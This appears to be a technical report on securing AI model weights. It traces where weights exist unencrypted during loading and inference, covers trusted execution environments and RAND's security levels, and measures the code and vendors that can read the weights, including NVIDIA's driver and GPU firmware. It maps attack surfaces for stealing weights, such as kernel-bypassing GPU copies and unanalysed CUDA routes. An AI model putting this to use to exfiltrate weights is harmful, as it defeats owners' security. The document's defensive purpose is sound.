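# Software that handles unencrypted model weights in AI training and inference

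## Where model weights exist unencrypted, and which software can read them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer to produce a response, so almost everything it can do depends on the weights. An owner can encrypt weights on a disk and on a network, but a processor needs the actual values to do the multiplication, so during computation they are in memory unencrypted, as *plaintext weights*. Any program that can read that memory can copy them.

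The running example here is a model with 100 billion parameters (learned numbers) stored at 2 bytes each. Its weights take up 200 GB, which is too large for the memory of most single GPUs but fits on a USB stick. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

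### Why anyone would steal weights

A thief who gets the weights avoids most of the cost of building the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes only the hardware for inference (the use of a finished model to answer requests) and knowledge of the architecture (the fixed arrangement of the model's layers). A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The owner's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply to the stolen copy. The study counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

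The know-how behind a model is harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes it as scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. Weights are a single digital artifact, so their owner may be able to list every place where a copy exists.

Developers can copy some of a model's capabilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Securing the software that handles the weights does not prevent distillation, but the warning suggests how much competitors value the capabilities.

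### Why encryption does not cover the moment of use

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) could in principle let a server compute on encrypted numbers. It allows additions and multiplications on ciphertexts, and the key holder can decrypt the result to get, at least approximately, what the same operations would give on the unencrypted numbers. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered FHE too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and the newest measurements support this assessment.

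Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran a Meta model with 8 billion parameters on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). One pass through the model took 366.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 data-center GPU. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, ran the same model on a prompt of the same length in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the pass takes milliseconds, because an H100 can read the model's 16 GB of weights from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, at 3.35 TB per second, and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes a similar time or less. TurboFHE on one GPU is therefore roughly ten thousand times slower than running the model unencrypted, and this model is less than a tenth the size of the 100-billion-parameter example.

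These systems also leave the weights unencrypted on the server and protect the user's prompt instead. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public information. If the weights were encrypted too, the server would have to multiply two ciphertexts wherever it now multiplies a ciphertext by a plaintext weight. That requires an additional operation, key switching, so it would probably take even more computation. Anyone who runs a large model today has to decrypt its weights first.

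### The path of one weight into a GPU

In this example, the model's 200 GB of weights are encrypted on a storage server, and an inference node with eight H100s is starting up. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least three of them. Spread evenly over all eight, it takes up 25 GB on each. We can follow a single weight, two bytes in the middle of a matrix, through this process.

The two bytes are encrypted on the storage server and on the network between the server and the node. An intruder in either place gets 200 GB of unreadable data, provided the key is stored elsewhere. The key is usually in a key-management service, a separate system that holds keys and releases them to programs that meet its conditions.

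The node's CPU decrypts the weights, using a program that depends on the set-up. With disk encryption, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) decrypts each block as it reads it and may keep the plaintext in its page cache, an area of memory for recently read file data. If the owner encrypted the weight files rather than the disk, the kernel's storage code handles only ciphertext, and the loader, typically a Python program, decrypts the files with a cryptographic library. In both cases, the decrypted weights are then in host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the CPU. The kernel can read them there, and an administrator's process can too unless something specifically prevents it.

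The loader parses the file, finds the matrix and splits it into pieces for the eight GPUs. Every library in the loader's process shares its memory, so a package imported to print progress bars can read the matrix as easily as the loading code can.

To move the weight to the GPU, the loader calls the GPU vendor's library, which runs in the same process and passes commands to the vendor's kernel driver. A GPU normally fetches data only from memory pages that the operating system has locked in place. If the weight is not in such a page, the vendor's software first copies it into a locked staging buffer, creating another plaintext copy. The kernel driver sets up the address tables that determine which memory the GPU can reach, so a malicious driver could send the data somewhere else even if it never touched the two bytes itself.

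The GPU then pulls the weight across the PCI Express bus. A 16-lane, fifth-generation link carries 63 GB per second, according to hardware figures listed by You et al., so each GPU could receive its 25 GB in about 0.4 seconds. On a machine without special protection, the bytes cross the bus unencrypted.

The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the inference server runs, which may be weeks. The server launches small GPU programs that read the weights again for each batch of work. Firmware on the GPU's control processors helps manage the chip while these programs run. Debugging tools with sufficient rights can also access this memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name memory dumps and performance counters as possible ways around the protection of an accelerator (a GPU or other chip that does most of a model's arithmetic). In host memory, the page cache and the staging buffer may still hold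 copies of the weights until other data overwrites them.

### The trusted computing base and its three classes

A system's *trusted computing base* (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that its owner has to trust, because any of it could break a stated security goal if it failed or were malicious. The TCB depends on the goal. A storage server that holds only ciphertext is outside the TCB if the goal is to keep weights from leaking, but inside it if the goal is to keep the model available, because the server could delete the files.

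Software in the TCB for plaintext weights falls into three classes. *Direct handlers*, such as the loader, read, copy or compute with the weights as part of their normal work. *Privileged code* does not need the weights but has the access rights to read them, as the Linux kernel does when the loader performs the decryption. *Loading and key-release code* controls which programs may run beside the weights or receive the key. The key-management service, for example, may never hold any weights, but a flaw in it can release the key to an attacker's program. A component's class can change with configuration. For example, the kernel is a direct handler if it decrypts the disk.

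The remedy differs for each kind of software. An owner can shrink or rewrite a direct handler, but some code has to load the weights and multiply with them. Hardware can prevent privileged code from reading the weights. Some key-release code has to remain, but it can be small because it handles keys and signatures rather than 200 GB of matrices.

Even if this code is well written, its size and exposure are a problem when the attacker is patient. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on this point: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail."

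### Training and inference

An inference node loads finished weights once, never changes them, and sends out little besides text. A training cluster, the group of connected machines that computes a model's weights, updates the weights at every step. Its accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the weights, and in many set-ups the weights themselves, through collective operations (data exchanges among a whole group of accelerators). Network cards often carry this traffic by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which reads and writes another machine's memory without involving its operating system in each transfer. The cluster also periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the optimizer's state (the running statistics needed to resume training) and is typically several times the size of the weights alone. Engineers also keep changing the code and inspecting what it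 does. RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, a public interface for customers, and installation at another organization's site. It also observes that most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them, so a narrow interface could stand between the weights and their users.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

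A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating-system kernel. A memory encryption engine encrypts data before they enter memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. Debugging features such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside a TEE. A virtual machine that runs in a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. The host's administrators cannot read its memory, but the virtual machine's own operating system remains in the trusted computing base (TCB).

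Attestation lets the owner check remotely what software is running. As the machine starts, it takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the boot code, the operating system and the application, and the hardware signs the result. A key-management service can compare the fingerprints with approved values and release the decryption key only if they match. This depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret, which the service provider has to guarantee. Attestation verifies only which code loaded, so an approved loader with an exploitable flaw still passes.

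When a model runs on an accelerator, the protected area has to extend to a second chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver weights to an accelerator that has its own TEE. In the first, only the accelerator obtains the key, so programs on the CPU just forward ciphertext and are outside the TCB for reading the weights. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, which keeps the loader and its operating system in the TCB. The white paper does not cover the connections between accelerators, which is a considerable gap for a 200 GB model that needs several. Commercial products handle these choices differently.

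### RAND's five security levels

The protection that weights need depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways to attack weights, and defined five cumulative security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | One measure that concerns the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights, on a best-effort basis |
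| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Keep all keys in a key-management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Give code that accesses the weights as little external code as possible |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Use confidential computing (TEEs with attestation) when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store the weights on a completely isolated network |

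The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND wants the code inside the TEE at SL4 to be specified in advance, audited and signed. Each additional component in the TEE makes that audit harder. RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first version of a standard for it.

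Leading companies appear to be some way below that. Security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to a Financial Times report that Mehta summarized in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). But according to Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or nation-states that chain together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

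Whether anyone can satisfy the SL3 rule on external code, let alone audit everything at SL4, depends on how many lines of code, from how many vendors, can read plaintext weights or let in other code that can. An inference node only has to load a fixed set of numbers and multiply with them, so it may need much less code than a training cluster. Estimates for both vary with what counts as a line and who counts as a vendor.

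## Counting the code: line counts, dependency graphs and software bills of materials

Several methods measure how much software can read plaintext weights, but each leaves out some of that code. Line counts show roughly how long an audit would take. A dependency graph shows which other packages a program brings in, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components with their versions and makers.

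### Source lines of code

A *source line of code* (SLOC) is a line of program text that is neither blank nor just a comment. Free tools such as cloc, scc and tokei identify the programming language of each file in a directory, usually from the filename, and count its source lines. Running the same tool on the same folders in the same version of the code should give the same number.

A program's line count depends partly on its language and layout. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-line example in C that sets x to y if x is smaller. The paper's assembly-language version takes five lines and prevents an eavesdropper on the memory traffic from learning whether the assignment took place. The C version would also fit on one line.

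Machine-generated code distorts counts much more. Hardware makers often use a program to write the header files that list a chip's registers, the addresses through which software controls the device. AMD's graphics driver in the Linux kernel includes very long files of this kind. They are almost entirely constants, so they inflate the line count but contain little for an auditor to check. If a project generates code during its build, a tool that counts lines beforehand will undercount.

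Closed binaries have no public source to count. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) could not analyse the source code of cuDNN and cuBLAS, the NVIDIA mathematical libraries that the frameworks they studied depend on. File size is a weak substitute for a line count, because compiling the same source for one more GPU architecture makes the file bigger without adding any source code. The core library of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running neural networks, takes up 881 MB in its GPU version and 482 MB in its CPU version. One PyTorch library contained compiled code for six GPU architectures.

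Some code does not exist until the program runs. PyTorch, for example, can generate and compile GPU programs for a particular model. A line count and the fingerprint taken for attestation as the machine starts both cover the compiler, but not the GPU programs it generates.

### Reference sizes, from seL4 to Linux

In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024) list the sizes of several well-known systems for comparison with Argos, their own system for checking computations on encrypted data. The reading times below assume, for illustration, that one person reads 1,000 lines a day, 220 days a year.

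| Software | Function | Approximate lines | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) | Tens of thousands | Weeks to months |
| Coreboot | Minimal firmware for starting a computer | 200,000 | 11 months |
| Xen | Hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) | 200,000 | 11 months |
| BIOS | Conventional firmware for starting a PC | 1.5 million | 7 years |
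| Linux | Operating-system kernel | 28 million | 127 years |

The Linux figure covers the whole source tree, including drivers for thousands of devices that any one machine lacks. An inference node compiles and loads only a fraction of that code, and how much depends on its configuration.

Argos has a security monitor of 18,000 lines, a cryptographic library of 20,000 and an application of 1,000 to 20,000. It also needs a runtime, a layer that provides basic services such as memory allocation. The custom runtime has 870 lines and the general-purpose alternative, Gramine, has 20,000, so choosing Gramine enlarges the smallest configuration by nearly half. Drean and colleagues leave out the processor's microcode, the security chip's firmware and the code for system management mode, a processor mode with more privileges than the operating system, because this code is not public and they consider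 it part of the hardware. Leaving out firmware would be a serious omission on a machine with accelerators, which run firmware of their own.

### How the counting rule changed Privado's size

Privado, a system by Grover and colleagues, runs image-recognition models in an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE for a single program. The enclave decrypts the weights and computes with them using Torch, a predecessor of PyTorch. Grover and colleagues put Torch's mathematical and neural-network libraries at about 30,000 lines of code.

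Most models need only some of this code. Privado's generator reads a description of the model and compiles only the Torch files that its layers require. Across 11 models, this cut the line count by between 33.2% and 44.9%, with an average of 34.7%. The calculation for an average model is

30,000 × (1 − 0.347) ≈ 19,600 lines.

Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues later compared Privado with their own system, Otak, in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020). They put Privado at 19,000 lines, which seems to come from this calculation, and Otak at 1,300, a ratio of 14.6. Using the full 30,000 lines would have made the ratio 23. Either figure for Privado is defensible, since the libraries total 30,000 lines and roughly 19,000 go into the enclave for one model.

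Both figures leave out code that Privado trusts. Its generator has 1,700 lines, and its converter, which rewrites Torch so that memory accesses do not reveal the user's input, has 1,437. Including them brings the total for an average model to about 22,700 lines. Both programs run before deployment, so they can be left out of a count of the code inside the enclave. But if the goal is to keep the weights secret, the generator belongs in the trusted computing base, because it reads the plaintext weights to encrypt them and a malicious generator could leak them. The Intel libraries that the generator builds into the enclave program also belong there, and they are not part of the 30,000 lines of Torch.

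Otak's other comparison uses a different counting rule. Nawaz and colleagues give 38,000 lines for TF Trusted, which runs a small version of the TensorFlow framework in an enclave. They counted only the header files that the enclave code includes, not all the code in the libraries it depends on. Header files often declare functions whose bodies are elsewhere, so the full count is probably higher. Otak's 1,300 lines also do less than the code in either of the other systems. They generate keys for a cryptographic protocol that ordinary machines at two cloud providers then use to run the model.

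### Dependency graphs

A package's *direct dependencies* are the packages it names as requirements. Its *indirect* or *transitive* dependencies are the requirements of those packages, the requirements of those, and so on. Package managers such as pip, the standard installer for Python, read the requirements from each package's metadata. Suppose a weight loader uses package A, which requires B, which requires C. The loader's programmers may never have heard of C, but if A and B load C into the same process, C can read the weights.

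*Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) presents dependency graphs for machine-learning containers, which bundle an application with the other software it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. The graphs start from packages with at least one file that a task had used, then add the packages those require, level by level. They show which packages each package depends on and which depend on it. A package that many others require is an attractive target for attackers because one malicious release can enter many programs.

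A dependency graph from a single package manager can miss most of the packages in a system. The 15 containers that Zhang and colleagues examined held 538 packages from pip, 1,051 from APT (which installs Linux software) and 203 from Conda (which handles several languages). Metadata from pip would have covered less than a third of them.

A dependency graph built from the requirements that pip reads also misses libraries bundled inside packages. The Linux version of the numerical package NumPy, for instance, normally includes a compiled copy of the OpenBLAS library but doesn't list it as a requirement, so OpenBLAS is absent from the graph. The graph doesn't show size either, so a package of 50 lines looks the same as one of a million.

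### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested, machine-readable inventory of a product's components. The current US guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and 13 other countries, and replaced a 2021 list. The guidance creates no new requirements, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

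Two open formats for software bills of materials are in wide use: SPDX, which is an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma International publishes. The US guidance accepts either and defines 17 data fields, 10 of them new since 2021.

Nine fields describe the SBOM document itself:

- its author and the author's digital signature
- the name and version of the data format
- the name and version of the tool that generated it
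- the document's own version and timestamp
- the stage of development at which the author generated it

The other eight describe each component:

- its name, version and producer
- its identifiers and licence
- a cryptographic hash of the executable file, and the algorithm behind the hash
- its dependency relationships

None of the fields in a software bill of materials (SBOM) records how many lines a component has or what data it can access. An SBOM can help count vendors, but someone still has to work out which components can read the weights.

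An SBOM's contents depend on the stage of development at which it is generated. One generated from source code lists the dependencies declared in the build files, whereas one generated from the finished binary lists the components that an analysis tool detects. A library added during the build may appear in only one of them. CISA calls for complete coverage, including transitive dependencies at any depth. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

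The guidance also affects who counts as a vendor. The 2021 list had a "supplier" field, which proved ambiguous when one organization wrote a program and another distributed it. The new field names the *producer*, the organization that created the component. A Linux distributor that packages software from 500 independent projects could count as one supplier under the old wording, but under the new wording the producers are the 500 projects. CISA expects some ambiguity to remain until there is an agreed method for identifying who creates software.

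An SBOM can list a closed binary by name, version and hash, but the customer generally depends on the vendor to disclose what is inside. An SBOM can also easily miss code that a programmer copied from another project. The guidance treats such code as effectively a dependency but lets the SBOM's author decide whether to document it as one. Like a line count, an SBOM omits code compiled at run time, because that code did not exist when the author made the list.

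In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems, to be used in addition to the general ones. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects revisions as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Code that is installed but never runs

Line counts and SBOMs normally include code that a particular machine never executes. A research group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has measured how much of this code machine-learning software contains, first by file and then by function.

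The 15 containers in the file-level study came from the TensorFlow and PyTorch projects and from NVIDIA. Zhang and colleagues used them to train, fine-tune or serve models for language and images. They logged each program's requests to the operating system to identify the files it accessed, then deleted the other files. This reduced the containers' sizes by 36% to 80%, and by more than half in 13 of the 15. One PyTorch container for fine-tuning a language model shrank from 8.52 GB to 1.74 GB. In the three containers that the researchers tested in detail, the models were as accurate as before.

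This method keeps a whole file if the program uses any part of it, and the largest files in machine-learning containers are libraries of hundreds of megabytes. Zhang and Ali-Eldin therefore looked for unused code inside the libraries. Their tool recorded which functions ran on the CPU. For the GPU, it intercepted a call that NVIDIA's driver makes once for each GPU program that the CPU launches, and recorded the program's name. It kept the whole block of compiled code containing each of these programs, because any other GPU programs they launch are in the same block. It then overwrote the unused code with zeros. The researchers reran every task and found no differences in the final results.

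The tests covered ten tasks on four frameworks. One task used the inference server vLLM (version 0.6.3) to run Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. It loaded 170 shared libraries, and the unused share depended heavily on the unit of measurement.

| Unit | Before removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of library files | 3,884 MB | 48% |
| CPU code, by size | 724 MB | 68% |
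| CPU code, by number of functions | 873,000 | 93% |
| GPU code, by size | 1,901 MB | 72% |
| GPU code, by number of blocks | 7,690 | 97% |

Removing 93% of the CPU functions still left about 61,000. Results on an H100 were similar, although the share of GPU blocks removed fell to 89%.

Much of the unused GPU code poses little risk. In every task, more than 80% of the removed blocks were for a different GPU architecture, and a GPU can load only blocks that match its own. Unused CPU code is riskier, because an attacker who takes control of a process may be able to jump to functions that the program never calls.

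The studies also show that switching from training to inference within a general-purpose framework saves little code. For a small image model in PyTorch, the libraries totalled 3,762 MB for training and 3,569 MB for inference. The tool removed 55% of each, leaving about 1,700 MB for training and 1,600 MB for inference. After trimming, a PyTorch container that trained an image model took up 1.79 GB, and one that served the same type of model took up 1.94 GB. Making an inference node's software much smaller would probably require replacing the framework. These tests used single machines, so they leave out the network and checkpoint software that a training cluster adds.

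An owner who wants to trim a framework can reuse some of the work from one model to the next. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared five tasks that used the same version of PyTorch's core library. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of functions that both used by the number that either used. The result was between 0.73 and 0.96 for CPU functions but only 0.06 to 0.42 for GPU programs, so the owner has to make a new list of GPU programs to keep for each model. Trimming can also remove a function that handles a rare error because it didn't run during the test, and the program would then fail when that error occurs.

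### Whether line counts predict vulnerabilities

More code gives programmers more chances to make mistakes, and within a single project the larger parts tend to have more bugs. Size predicts the number of bugs much less reliably when comparing projects that differ in purpose, language and scrutiny.

In the container study, machine-learning packages were the main source of unused bytes, but generic packages, a category that includes the download tool curl, were the main source of reported vulnerabilities. This may partly reflect where people have looked for flaws. Zhang and colleagues used two scanners, Grype and Trivy, which create an SBOM and compare it with public databases of known vulnerabilities. The scanners cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, and outsiders have less opportunity to find flaws in closed libraries such as cuDNN, so a clean scan of a closed binary is weak evidence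 that it is safe.

Between 66% and 99% of the known vulnerabilities were in material that the tasks did not need. Deleting that material is worthwhile, but these percentages overstate the gain for weight security, because a flaw in a program that never starts cannot leak the weights by itself. It may still help an intruder who is already on the machine.

The code's language and exposure to attack matter at least as much as its length. The security monitor in Argos is written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. Code that parses requests from the internet is more exposed than the same amount of code that multiplies matrices.

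Line counts are more reliable for estimating audit work, which RAND's SL4 requires for code in the TEE. A 20% difference between two counts means little, since the choice of tool or folders could explain it, but the difference between 20,000 lines and 28 million determines whether a small team can read the code.

### The record for each component

The component inventory in the following sections uses a record with six fields. The example on the right is for the Torch libraries in Privado.

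| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The release that the figures describe | Torch, as used in 2018 |
| Published line count | The number, its source and what it includes | About 30,000 for the mathematical and neural-network libraries (Grover and colleagues) |
| Closed binaries | Their names and file sizes | No published size |
| Suppliers | The organizations that produce the code, and the distributor if different | The Torch project |
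| Class | Direct handler, privileged code, or loading and key-release code | Direct handler |
| Presence | Training, inference or both | Inference |

A line count needs a version and date because the software grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that TensorFlow had added an average of 0.5 million lines a year and PyTorch 0.4 million. The count can also jump, as PyTorch's did in 2018 when the project absorbed another framework, Caffe2.

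Under "suppliers", the record follows CISA's definition of a producer. If a component's class depends on the configuration, the record gives the configuration too.

Where there is no published line count, the entry is "no published count". File size does not provide a usable estimate.

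## The NVIDIA driver and GPU firmware

Programs normally access an NVIDIA GPU only through NVIDIA's driver, which also loads firmware onto the GPU at each startup. Both the driver and the firmware can access plaintext weights. The H100s in the running example belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the first with a confidential-computing mode. In this mode, the GPU becomes a TEE that exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine.

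Much of what outsiders know about this layer comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of that mode on the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) added logging to the driver source code that NVIDIA publishes, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

### The driver on the CPU

One part of the driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, and another runs inside each program that uses the GPU.

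The kernel part consists of five modules (loadable pieces of kernel code), according to NVIDIA's driver documentation. The main one, nvidia.ko, is the *kernel-mode driver*, which starts the GPU, allocates its memory and controls which host memory it can reach. It runs with the kernel's full rights, so it is privileged code. The *unified-memory driver*, nvidia-uvm.ko, gives the CPU and GPU a single address space and moves pages of memory between them when one accesses data in the other's memory. This driver is a direct handler if the loader keeps weights in such pages, and privileged code otherwise.

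Two of the other modules support displays, and the last, nvidia-peermem.ko, lets network cards access GPU memory. Any loaded module has full kernel privileges, so a server without a screen is safer without the display modules.

The *CUDA user-mode driver* is a library in the loader's process. It turns calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, into commands for the hardware. It is a direct handler because it copies the weights to the GPU. It can also write GPU memory to a file after a crash.

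### The processors inside the GPU

Three small control processors on the H100 matter here, and all of them run NVIDIA's firmware.

The *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP) starts first and checks the signature on the next firmware, so its own firmware counts as loading and key-release code.

The *GPU System Processor* (GSP) initializes the chip and manages its resources, work that the driver used to do on the CPU. Its main program is GSP-RM ("resource manager"). A separate image, GSP-FMC ("first mutable code"), loads and checks GSP-RM.

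*SEC2*, the secure processor, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory that programs have released. It also signs attestation reports, according to NVIDIA's patents.

The GSP can read GPU memory, including the protected region that holds the weights in confidential mode. The host cannot read this region, so when the kernel-mode driver needs data from it, the GSP reads the data, encrypts it and copies it to host memory. Gu and colleagues recorded 453 reads and 3,941 writes by this route during the life of one virtual machine, each of 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers this small were probably housekeeping data rather than weights, but GSP-RM counts as privileged code because it can access the region that holds the weights.

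### Start-up

An H100 starts in roughly this order, according to Gu and colleagues:

1. On boards that have one, a Microchip controller authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, which is code fixed in the chip, checks the firmware as well.
2. The kernel-mode driver takes GSP-FMC and GSP-RM from the driver package and puts them in ordinary host memory.
3. The driver sends the FSP the address of GSP-FMC, along with its hash, public key and signature.
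4. The FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets the code run.
5. GSP-FMC reserves GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
6. The GSP starts SEC2. This step rests on a post in NVIDIA's developer forum, because the handover happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it.

In confidential mode, the kernel-mode driver and the GSP also agree on a master secret, which yields 44 session keys on an H100: 32 for the copy engines (the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory) and six each for the GSP and SEC2. An attacker who controls the kernel-mode driver can access the keys for all encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU, so the driver remains in the TCB even in this mode.

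The chip rejects any firmware image that NVIDIA has not signed. This stops an intruder from loading altered firmware, but it also stops the machine's owner from removing the parts of GSP-RM that an inference node does not need.

### Copying weights to the GPU

Each GPU in the example receives 25 GB of weights. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces what happens when a program uses CUDA to copy data to a GPU on a machine without special protection.

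The user-mode driver first writes the copy commands into a *pushbuffer*, an area of memory that the GPU can read. The commands give the source, destination and length of the copy. The driver then adds an 8-byte entry with the pushbuffer's address and length to a queue that the GPU reads. Finally, it writes to the *doorbell*, a GPU register that signals new work.

The GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to a copy engine. The copy engine reads the weights from host memory and writes them to GPU memory. When the copy is complete, the GPU signals this to the program by writing an agreed value to a fixed location in memory.

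The operating-system kernel takes no part in these steps. The kernel-mode driver has already set up the address tables and given the program access to the doorbell, so the closed library sends commands straight to the hardware. This saves time, but it also means that logging in the kernel would normally not record the copy, or a copy from GPU memory back to the host.

Yan and colleagues had to modify the open kernel-mode driver to see the commands. Their change made the CPU pause the program at every write to the doorbell, so they could read each batch of commands in full, including those for a 64 MB copy. An owner could use the same method to check what the closed driver does in a particular run, but not what it might do in other runs.

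### Published source and signed binaries

NVIDIA offers the kernel modules in a proprietary version and an open one, which it has published since 2022. Hopper GPUs work with either, but confidential computing requires the open version. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and all later GPUs also require the open version. According to NVIDIA, the user-mode parts are identical with either version and remain closed. Most of the logic for handling CUDA operations is in these closed parts.

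According to NVIDIA's notes for version 530.41.03, the published source of the open modules is produced by processing code shared with the proprietary driver, so a line count measures the processed version. The modules must also match the version of the GSP firmware and the user-mode driver, so an owner who approves one release of the source after an audit must accept the closed parts of the same release. NVIDIA's installer contains precompiled open modules, and an owner who wants to run exactly the audited code has to build it from source.

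No published line count for the open modules seems to name both a version and a counting tool. For the firmware, there are only file sizes. According to threedots.ovh, the GSP image in driver 515.43.04, from 2022, was a single 39 MB program with separate data sections for several GPU generations. Debian's package of GSP firmware for version 550.163.01 takes up 61 MB once installed. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that each file in the driver package covers one or more GPU generations, so a given GPU does not need all 61 MB.

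Nova, a much smaller Linux kernel driver for NVIDIA GPUs, is being developed in Rust. Its core had 6,872 source lines in December 2025, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025). One person reading 1,000 lines a day could read the core in seven days. Nova could then start the GSP on two earlier GPU generations, Ampere and Ada. Support for Hopper and Blackwell was in progress, and an interface for computing had yet to be added. The project aims to match the features of NVIDIA's open modules, so the driver will grow. Krummrich and Hubbard's *Nova* (2026) still described it as under development in October 2026.

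Nova is this small partly because it relies on GSP-RM. Nouveau, the older open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, can use the same firmware, as NVIDIA explained when it added GSP images to Linux's shared firmware collection (Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*). Replacing the kernel driver would give an auditor far less source to read, but GSP-RM would still have access to the weights.

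### AMD's open driver

AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux itself and is the largest driver in it. According to OSTechNix, it has about 6.35 million lines in Linux 7.2, including the component for computing. That is far more than Nova has, though most of those lines are not program logic.

In February 2026, about 4.4 million of the just over 6 million lines were in header files and 1.6 million were in C source files, according to Ferramentas Linux's *The Linux Kernel's Colossus* (2026). Most of the headers are machine-generated lists of nearly every register on each generation of chip, whether or not the driver uses it. The compiler ignores register names that the C code never uses, so most of these lines add nothing to the compiled driver.

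The C files are the better measure for an audit. At the same reading speed, one person would need about 7 years to read them and 27 years to read the whole driver. Both estimates are somewhat high because the totals appear to include blank lines and comments. The C files also cover many generations of hardware, but a server has only one.

Comparing AMD's line count with NVIDIA's would be misleading even if NVIDIA's modules had a published count. NVIDIA has moved much of its driver's work into GSP-RM, closed firmware whose lines outsiders can't count. AMD's GPUs also need closed firmware, but more of their management code is probably in the kernel driver, where it is public and included in the count.

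### What outsiders could not establish

The H100 study found six routes by which data travel between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the host and can watch or alter everything outside the two protected areas.

| Route | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands between the kernel-mode driver and the GSP | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable data about each command |
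| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted, but the time taken can reveal the size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted, with one visible pointer of low risk |
| Unified memory | Mostly encrypted, with some SEC2 queue data exposed |
| Memory wiping | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA, including model weights | Unknown |

None of these findings shows weights leaking. But the route that carries the weights is the only one the researchers could not reach a conclusion about, because the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver are both closed source.

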